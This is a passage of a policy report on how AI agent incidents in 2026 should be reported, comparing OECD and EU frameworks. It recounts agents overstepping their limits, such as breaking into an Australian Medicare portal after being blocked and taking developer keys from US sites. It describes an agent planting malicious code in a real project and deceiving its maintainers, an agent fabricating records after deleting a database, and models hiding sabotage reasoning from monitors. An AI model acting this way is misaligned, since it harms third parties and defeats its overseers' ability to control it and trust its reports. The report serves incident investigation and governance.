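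METR does not appear to have reported on the incidents by early December. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. On 5 November, METR published a long report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

That report still gives some idea of what to look for in the forthcoming one. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. A smaller review in October had stricter terms, but Anthropic redacted nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"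 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. That review relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so there was less confidential information to remove.

METR also runs its own agent evaluations, which could go wrong in the same way. METR (2026) wrote at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. METR says that by then it had raised commitments of about US$71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. It may need this funding because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all turned to it.

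## OpenAI agents on government websites

OpenAI also searched its stored records after the Hugging Face break-in. By 12 August it had found that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

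### What the agent did

The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models looked up answers to questions about Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

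Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and the agent first used it normally. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

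The information was of little value, and ministers called the impact minor, but the agent's task makes the case more worrying than the damage suggests. The agents that attacked outsiders during tests at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all been told to hack something. This agent had been given a research question that a student could have answered from published tables or reported as unanswerable. The case shows that an agent can start hacking without being given a hacking task. However, one break-in among billions of runs is little evidence of how often this happens, and the missing safeguards may have contributed.

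The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's agents had also visited three other government sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, and that the visits appeared "entirely normal". This is hard to reconcile with the later account that the agents tried and failed to get the institute's non-public data. Marles may have meant only that the agents had obtained nothing private. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth.

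### Why nobody noticed in June

Services Australia did not detect the break-in. The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, has since asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Old systems were a known weakness. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a 2026 advisory in which the Department of Home Affairs told agencies that the best defence against AI-assisted attacks was to fix long-neglected security basics.

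OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in from the start but did not find the record for almost two months. It began looking only after the Hugging Face attack in July, and the search covered billions of evaluation and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review around 50 petabytes of data, costing more than US$500,000 a day. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might never have become known if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia.

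KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in a way they should not. He said this had let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

### From OpenAI's files to the prime minister

OpenAI waited another four weeks after its security team recorded the incident, then emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. The email, which described a "security vulnerability", arrived at 2.42 in the morning and went unread for almost 36 hours.

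| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 88 |
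| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the August delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI had opportunities to say something sooner. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about the break-in by then.

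On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, including a German wiki. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Five days later, it sent the email to Services Australia's public inbox.

Services Australia moved faster than OpenAI but was slow to tell the rest of the government. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, it reported the incident on 15 September to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for national cyber defence, and the minister heard the same week. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which advises the government, learned of the incident nine days after the email. The institute was the obvious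 body to ask whether other agencies should look for the same behaviour, but neither OpenAI nor Services Australia contacted it at the start.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in at a press conference in New York. He said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might publish first.

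### The hearing and the rapid review

Kwon appeared before parliament's joint committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised, called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That would explain which inbox OpenAI wrote to, but a company that saw the break-in as purely technical would have had less reason to wait a month.

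Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government sites. OpenAI said it would welcome a legal duty to report. The committee does not appear to have published conclusions about the incident by early December.

The government's own rapid review was quicker. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several bodies, including the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings. Services Australia, which had missed the break-in, helped to review the government's response to it, and without the findings outsiders cannot tell how critical the review was of the agency. Most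 of the public information about the nine days after the email comes from the messages that Gallagher tabled on 23 November at a senator's request.

News reports sometimes overstated what the government had decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* wrote that Australia would make it mandatory for AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. The review's third recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. Ministers do, however, plan to introduce a bill in 2027 that would include mandatory protections, and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties.

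Another recommendation is for the government to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them. It cites Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what an organisation tells them about a cyberattack. Similar protection would give a developer less reason to keep validating the facts before reporting. The review also suggests considering a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would apply to companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The two proposals could work together if the protection covers prompt reporting but not the carelessness that led to the incident.

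### Existing Australian duties

No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

Australia's Privacy Act includes a duty to notify data breaches, but it applies when someone gains access to personal information and serious harm is likely. The agent apparently saw only aggregate statistics and system files. The duty also falls on the organisation that holds the information, in this case Services Australia, which reported 89 such breaches in 2024–25, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Even if the agent had opened patient records, the Act would have required a report from Services Australia, which did not know about the break-in, but not from OpenAI, which did.

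Australia's criminal law prohibits computer intrusions, but the ban does not oblige anyone to warn the victim. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecutor would also have had trouble finding a person who intended the intrusion.

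### Probes of US government sites

On 25 September, two days after Albanese's press conference, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had collected public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, accessed non-public information or changed the regulator's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

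The agents had still exceeded their instructions. They reposted the SEC information elsewhere on the internet, and at the Department of Education they found developer keys, which programs use to request government data. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies. The SEC confirmed that the agents had accessed only public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence that they had affected its website or databases.

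Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI models, reported more activity than OpenAI had confirmed. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It also found unsanctioned activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, though it could not firmly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Website owners and outside researchers may therefore notice activity that a developer's own search has missed or not yet reached.

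OpenAI said that it notifies organisations when it finds a possible effect on their systems. It does not appear to have published the dates of its warnings to the US agencies, so the delay cannot be calculated as it can for Australia. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of other cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Fortune also wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although some state laws require reports of narrower kinds of event.

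### When should the clock start?

Albanese complained of a delay of almost three months, counted from the break-in, while OpenAI defended only the four weeks after it had recorded the incident. A legal deadline has to specify which event starts the period. If Australian law had given OpenAI three days to notify the victim, for example, those days could have run from the break-in or from the date OpenAI recorded the incident.

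If the three-day deadline had run from the break-in, the notice would have been due on 22 June, when apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. A company cannot report what it has not found, so such a rule would in effect punish poor monitoring. Requiring monitoring directly would be fairer, at least for agents with internet access. Without that requirement, a deadline that starts at detection rewards a company for not looking. Here, 54 of the 83 days passed before the first dated record of detection.

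If the three days had started at detection, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. But detection is hard to define, because a search through billions of runs produces many false alarms, as Anthropic's review did. The three days could instead start once someone at the company has read the record and has reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent entered or changed an outsider's system without permission.

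Australia's Privacy Act allows more time. An organisation that suspects a data breach must assess it promptly and take reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. It must notify people once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach meets the legal test. If OpenAI first suspected a break-in on 12 August, its 29 days would have been within the 30-day limit. That limit is therefore too long for a first warning about an intrusion, though it may be suitable for deciding which patients to contact.

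The remaining option is to wait until the company has confirmed that an agent was responsible. This rule would give the company a lot of control over when it has to report. OpenAI has not published when it finished validating the facts, and if it finished on 9 September, an email the next day would have counted as prompt. A developer also needs this confirmation less than a victim does. Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it but could not identify the model, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare break-in in its own agent's records. OpenAI still needed to check how far the agent had got, and Services Australia could help with that. The agency confirmed the flaw four days after it read the email.

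Reporting deadlines are therefore best counted from reasonable suspicion, with a short deadline for a first notice and a later one for a fuller notice. The first notice could include little more than which system the agent had reached, when, and what the company did not yet know. Some of these warnings would be wrong and security staff would lose time on them, but that seems acceptable if victims are told while they still have their logs.

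The rule must also define when notice counts as given. OpenAI could claim to have given notice at 2.42 am on 10 September, although nobody at Services Australia knew about it until the following afternoon. The rule could count notice as given only once someone able to act has acknowledged it. Services Australia has a security operations centre staffed around the clock, so a phone call there would have avoided most of the 36-hour delay.

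## What a report on an agent incident should contain

A first warning to a victim can be a few lines long, but a full report has to explain why the agent acted as it did, which a description of the harm does little to show. Suppose an agent emails a company's confidential price list to a stranger. Training may have taught the model to put finishing tasks above almost everything else. The operator may have told it to "send the prices to the client" without naming the client. The email program may have filled in the wrong address, or the agent may have had access to files it did not need. A web page may have contained hidden instructions to send the list. The stranger receives the same document in every case, but the company needs a different remedy for each cause, and choosing the wrong one would leave another leak just as likely.

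### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They adapted the idea from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back to the supervision and management decisions that made it likely.

System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). A fault in any of these can affect every user, and even the developer may struggle to find it. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

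Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across, which vary from one occasion to the next. Examples include vague instructions, excessive permissions and web pages with hidden commands.

Cognitive errors are the last step in the chain before the harm. An agent can make them when observing, understanding, deciding or acting. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose a risky way to collect card details, or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that a model thinks like a person.

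An investigator needs the right records to test these explanations. Ezell and colleagues divide them into three groups, and distinguish the records that belong in every report from those a company should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and its scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
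| System documentation and access | Exact version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Training details, a log of changes, secure access to the same version of the model |
| Tool details | Each tool, its version, and what it lets the agent do and reach | What the agent did with the tool, how it gained access, what the tool returned |

Records of the model's reasoning and actions are among the few that provide evidence about all three classes of cause. Most other records provide evidence about only one. For example, a log of software changes can reveal a system factor but not a misleading web page.

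Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, to show what happens without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not state in its public notices whether Copilot had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

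The maintainer of AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate such incidents, criticises the framework for leaving out agents that pursue their own goals and for offering no method for weighing rival explanations. The first criticism goes a little too far, since the framework's decision errors include choosing the wrong goal, and Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that manipulates a customer. The second is fair. An investigator could file AISI's July attack under "understanding" if the agent believed its targets were simulated, or under "decision-making" if it did not care whether they were. Choosing between these explanations took months of replays. The framework provides the access needed for such replays but doesn't explain how to do them.

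### The OECD's common form

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wants incident reports that governments can compare. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a reporting form for the OECD with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started with 88 criteria from four existing sources, including a portal for product recalls, kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources, and added 19 to fill gaps.

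Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The date, the name and version of the system, and the organisation behind it are optional.

Leaving these details optional makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, because a victim may not know them. Hugging Face, for example, could describe its break-in in detail before it knew which model was responsible. But Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory, and authorities should do so for developers, who do know these details.

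The form also has no specific field for an agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, the date somebody discovered the incident, or the people they told. A submitter could put all this under "additional information", but authorities could not easily compare the answers. A government that relied on the form's dates could not work out how long OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in before writing to Services Australia.

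### The July incident on both forms

The public record of AISI's own incident is unusually full, so it is a fair test of both frameworks. The table below covers the seven mandatory OECD criteria and eight of the optional ones. The entry for the action taken cites iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, which reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour.

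| OECD criterion | Mandatory | Entry for the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing |
| Description | Yes | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project |
| Relation to the AI system | Yes | Direct cause, and human error by the operator |
| Submitter | Yes | AISI, a government body and user of the models |
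| Supporting material | Yes | Announcement and technical report, but not the full transcripts |
| Severity | Yes | "Serious hazard" or "incident", depending on what counts as harm |
| Type of harm | Yes | AISI found none; possibly reputational |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | 25 July 2026 |
| System and version | No | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; no exact settings in the announcement |
| Quantity of harm | No | No count of the people contacted in the announcement |
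| Link to training data | No | Empty |
| Interaction of several AI systems | No | Yes, later agents reused accounts and files |
| Autonomy | No | High, with no human in the loop |
| Action taken | No | Ended the runs, cleaned up with GitHub, scanned about 40,000 old transcripts |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Partial, since the replays need transcripts that are not public |

A submitter could fill in every mandatory field, but three of them would require some debate first. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Based on AISI's finding, what happened in July was a hazard, so the submitter would have to name a type of harm that had not occurred. However, the agent also tried to discredit Demir, the student who raised the alarm, and reputational harm is one of the types listed on the form.

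The field for the AI system's role fits agents poorly. Perset and colleagues define a "direct cause" as a malfunction or erroneous output, and give the example of a self-driving car that misreads a road signal. They define operator error as a case where the system may work as intended but someone configures or monitors it badly. AISI did configure and monitor its test badly, but an agent that invents a second identity to support its own code isn't malfunctioning in the way that car is. A submitter could choose "other" and explain, which would make the entry more accurate but harder to count.

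The framework from Ezell and colleagues leaves more gaps.

| Class of cause | What the public record contains | What AISI's announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and five other models took none | Training records, system prompt, scaffolding |
| Context: task | Faulty instructions in some runs and no ban on deceiving people | The full instructions and the number of faulty runs |
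| Context: tools | Open internet access | A complete list of tools and permissions |
| Context: information | An unrelated project that the agent found by keyword, and files left by other agents | The full results of the agent's searches |
| Cognitive errors | The agent apparently mistook a real project for part of the exercise, then chose to deceive its maintainers | The raw chain of thought |

A reader could use the completed OECD form to count the July incident, but would need the records in the last column to explain it. No single organisation holds all of those records. AISI has the instructions, tool settings and transcripts, while Anthropic has the training records for Mythos 5. When a tester runs another company's model, the final report should therefore include parts from both the tester and the company. AISI and Anthropic came close to this with their separate studies in October,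 but nobody had required them to.

### Near misses and tests

AISI found that the events of July caused no actual harm, so a reporting scheme that covers only actual harm would have missed them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that most official definitions require harm to have happened, while several independent databases also accept near misses. It cites two Georgetown University researchers, Dixon and Frase, who would make every incident and near miss reportable. That would help authorities spot hazards before they hurt anyone, but it would also bring in a great many reports. When Anthropic ran a wide search of its own records, the first filter flagged millions of harmless transcripts.

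A workable threshold for reporting might be whether an agent acted on an outside person or system without permission. Both the July attack and the Medicare break-in meet it, even if neither did any damage. An agent's attempt to access something blocked inside its own sandbox does not, and the company could log such attempts and report only the totals.

The same threshold would settle most questions about tests. If an agent sends a malicious file to a real maintainer during a test, the tester should report it, because the person who receives the file doesn't care whether it came from a test. An attack on an invented maintainer in a simulation belongs in a research paper instead, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a duty to report every instance would burden the most thorough testers most. Sidhu and colleagues limit their own discussion of monitoring to systems in use.

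The report should also count runs, actions and victims separately, since Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

### Speed, secrecy and protection

An early report lets victims act, but its explanation of the cause may later be revised, as Anthropic's July report showed. Reporting in stages addresses this, and the main disagreement is over how much the first stage should include. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template leaves the definitive cause to a final report, whereas the OECD's form includes causal categories from the outset. The Commission's approach is safer for agent incidents. If Anthropic had ticked a box for operator error in July, that entry could have stayed in a database long after the company changed its mind. Sidhu and colleagues also mention marking each date as known, estimated or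 unknown, and the same labels would work for causes.

An incident's full logs can contain personal data, passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so publishing them could harm more people. But Ezell and colleagues warn that if only regulators see the records, those regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them, and the public cannot tell whether the analysis led to any action. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

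For a serious incident, a company could write a confidential report and a public one, and have an outsider confirm that the public version omits nothing important to the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues attached a statement of this kind to their report on the Hugging Face attack. Leaving out names protects people less than it may seem to. AISI did not name Demir, but Reuters found him, as SC Media noted.

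People who report an incident may also need protection from their employer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic design choices. The OECD form requires submitters to give their details, including an email address and employer. This discourages false reports and lets officials ask questions, but it could deter an engineer who thinks her company is hiding a break-in. An office could collect her name but keep it secret, as NASA does for pilots. Fully anonymous reports would protect her better, but officials couldn't ask her for the logs.

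Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reports. Protection like Australia's Limited Use rules would ease that worry, but it would also limit how authorities could use a company's own report, which may be the best evidence they have.

### Keeping the chain of thought

Investigators want the chain of thought more than any other record, but they also have the most reason to distrust it. In a separate evaluation, AISI checked whether models reasoned about sabotage while presenting their work as benign. In cases where a model had already reasoned about sabotage and continued with it, AISI found this discrepancy 65 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Anthropic models. Without the chain of thought, an investigator would have seen only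 the model's benign account of its work.

But the chain of thought can mislead, as it did when Anthropic first explained its incidents. Investigators should therefore keep it as evidence of what the model wrote, and test separately whether it explains what the model did. AI Investigations recommends treating an agent's later answers the same way, and advises responders not to start by asking the agent why it acted.

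These records take up storage and may contain users' private information, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its tests, it would have erased the record of the Medicare break-in before discovering the break-in. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period that a company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier work. Tests of hacking with the safeguards off involve little customer data, so companies should keep those records for years.

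Developers run a less obvious risk if they also use the records for training. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. A developer that trained the suspicious passages out of its models would see fewer of them in its logs and know less about what its agents were doing. Investigators' records are therefore best kept apart from training data.

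Responders can also destroy evidence in the first hour. AI Investigations warns that shutting an agent down may erase its state, and recommends revoking its passwords first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and ending the process only as a last resort. When an agent is attacking somebody, stopping it quickly matters more than preserving evidence, and AISI was right to end its runs within an hour. The website's maintainer found no standard for preserving an agent's session. Investigators must also establish whether the agent could alter its own record. In July 2025, an agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database and then fabricated records.

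### Evidence from outside

Developers and testers hold most of these records, but outsiders also notice many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Several public collections try to gather what outsiders have seen.

The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, accepts submissions from anyone and includes near misses. Its entry for the July events, *Incident 1633* (2026), has a short description, lists of the organisations and systems involved, and links to four reports, including AISI's own. This is enough to find the case and count it. But the entry dates the start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does, and lists software developers and GitHub users as harmed, although its description states that AISI identified no harm. The page also lists similar cases that software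 selects by comparing texts, including one in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant. The editors themselves chose Meta's test incident, which is much more similar.

In collections that depend on news reports, single entries can also represent very different amounts of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry in the OECD's incident monitor, but it covers a study of nearly 700 cases.

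That study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from AISI. It looked for misconduct by AI systems in posts on X, where users often share screenshots of odd behaviour. The researchers searched for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers kept those that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

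| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The researchers compared Opus 4.6's scores with those of two people on 52 posts. The model agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two people agreed with each other. This supports the scores, but it doesn't show that the posts are real, since a forged screenshot can also fool a careful reader. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary errors, and they accept that some false reports may remain.

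Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means the evidence looks clear but is partial, concerns something minor or raises doubts about credibility. None scored 9. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their term "scheming-related" also covers agents that openly disobey. The columnist Bordoloi complained that the study's language was "doing the heavy lifting instead of its data", which is a fair criticism of the headline total.

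The study counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7 times over the same period, so more talk about misbehaving AI cannot easily explain the whole rise. But the study does not measure how much people were using agents. If use had grown fivefold, incidents could have risen this much without any agent becoming less reliable.

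The sample is also skewed towards people who use X, recognise that something has gone wrong and want others to know. It will miss companies that don't disclose their incidents and agents that successfully hide what they did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues excluded experiments, so their method would have left out the July attack even if Demir had posted about it. The study is good evidence that users encounter such behaviour outside laboratories, and a useful source of cases to investigate, but it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs.

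METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) uses stricter criteria and lists far fewer cases. It includes 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five of the 44 involve both.

The study's highest-scoring case, with 8 out of 9, shows the limits of public evidence. In February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. According to AI Investigations, nobody has reliably identified the person who deployed the agent, and people still dispute how far it acted alone. Both accounts could be right if the supposed owner was anonymous, but then nobody can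 confirm that the prompt was genuine. Whoever ran the agent presumably has the logs that could settle the matter.

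## European Union reporting rules

The EU AI Act requires some companies to report incidents, including American companies that sell in Europe, whereas public incident databases depend on what people choose to share. The reporting duty that best fits AI agents already applies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. But legislators wrote the Act mainly for products on the market, and most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

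### Two duties to report

Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category based mostly on a system's purpose. The category includes software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in a medical device. The provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it occurred. Some reports go to the EU AI Office instead. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this office oversees systems a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

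Article 55 concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are versatile models capable enough to cause harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya requires the provider to do this "without undue delay".

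| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Who receives the report | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Position in December 2026 | Postponed in practice | Applies, and the Commission can enforce it |

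Article 55 contains the relevant duty, because the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 ran on powerful general-purpose models and a hacking test is not one of the high-risk uses.

Neither article requires a company to tell the victim or the public. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a European health portal instead of the Australian one, OpenAI could have met its duty under the AI Act by reporting to the European Commission. EU data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches to the authorities, but, as in Australia, that duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data.

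### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

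DLA Piper (2025) criticises the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The definition refers to a system, while Article 55 regulates models, but an agent made up of a model and its tools is a system in the ordinary sense. The definition also requires one of the four results to have happened, so it excludes near misses by agents.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems, but it is the best indication of how officials understand the definition.

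The draft sets a fairly high threshold. A&O Shearman notes that an interference with fundamental rights would have to be significant and large-scale. The draft's other factors include whether property damage is permanent (Taylor Wessing, 2025) and how far environmental damage is reversible.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to each other. The criticism proved apt six months later, when hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

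The Commission published a separate reporting template for systemic-risk models in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider reporting an incident to be an admission of wrongdoing. This should encourage reporting, though it is weaker than a promise not to use the report as evidence.

### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

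The requirement to report "without undue delay" gives a company little idea of how long it has. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadline in days. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary.

| Result of the incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
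| Widespread infringement (an unlawful act that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days | No category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

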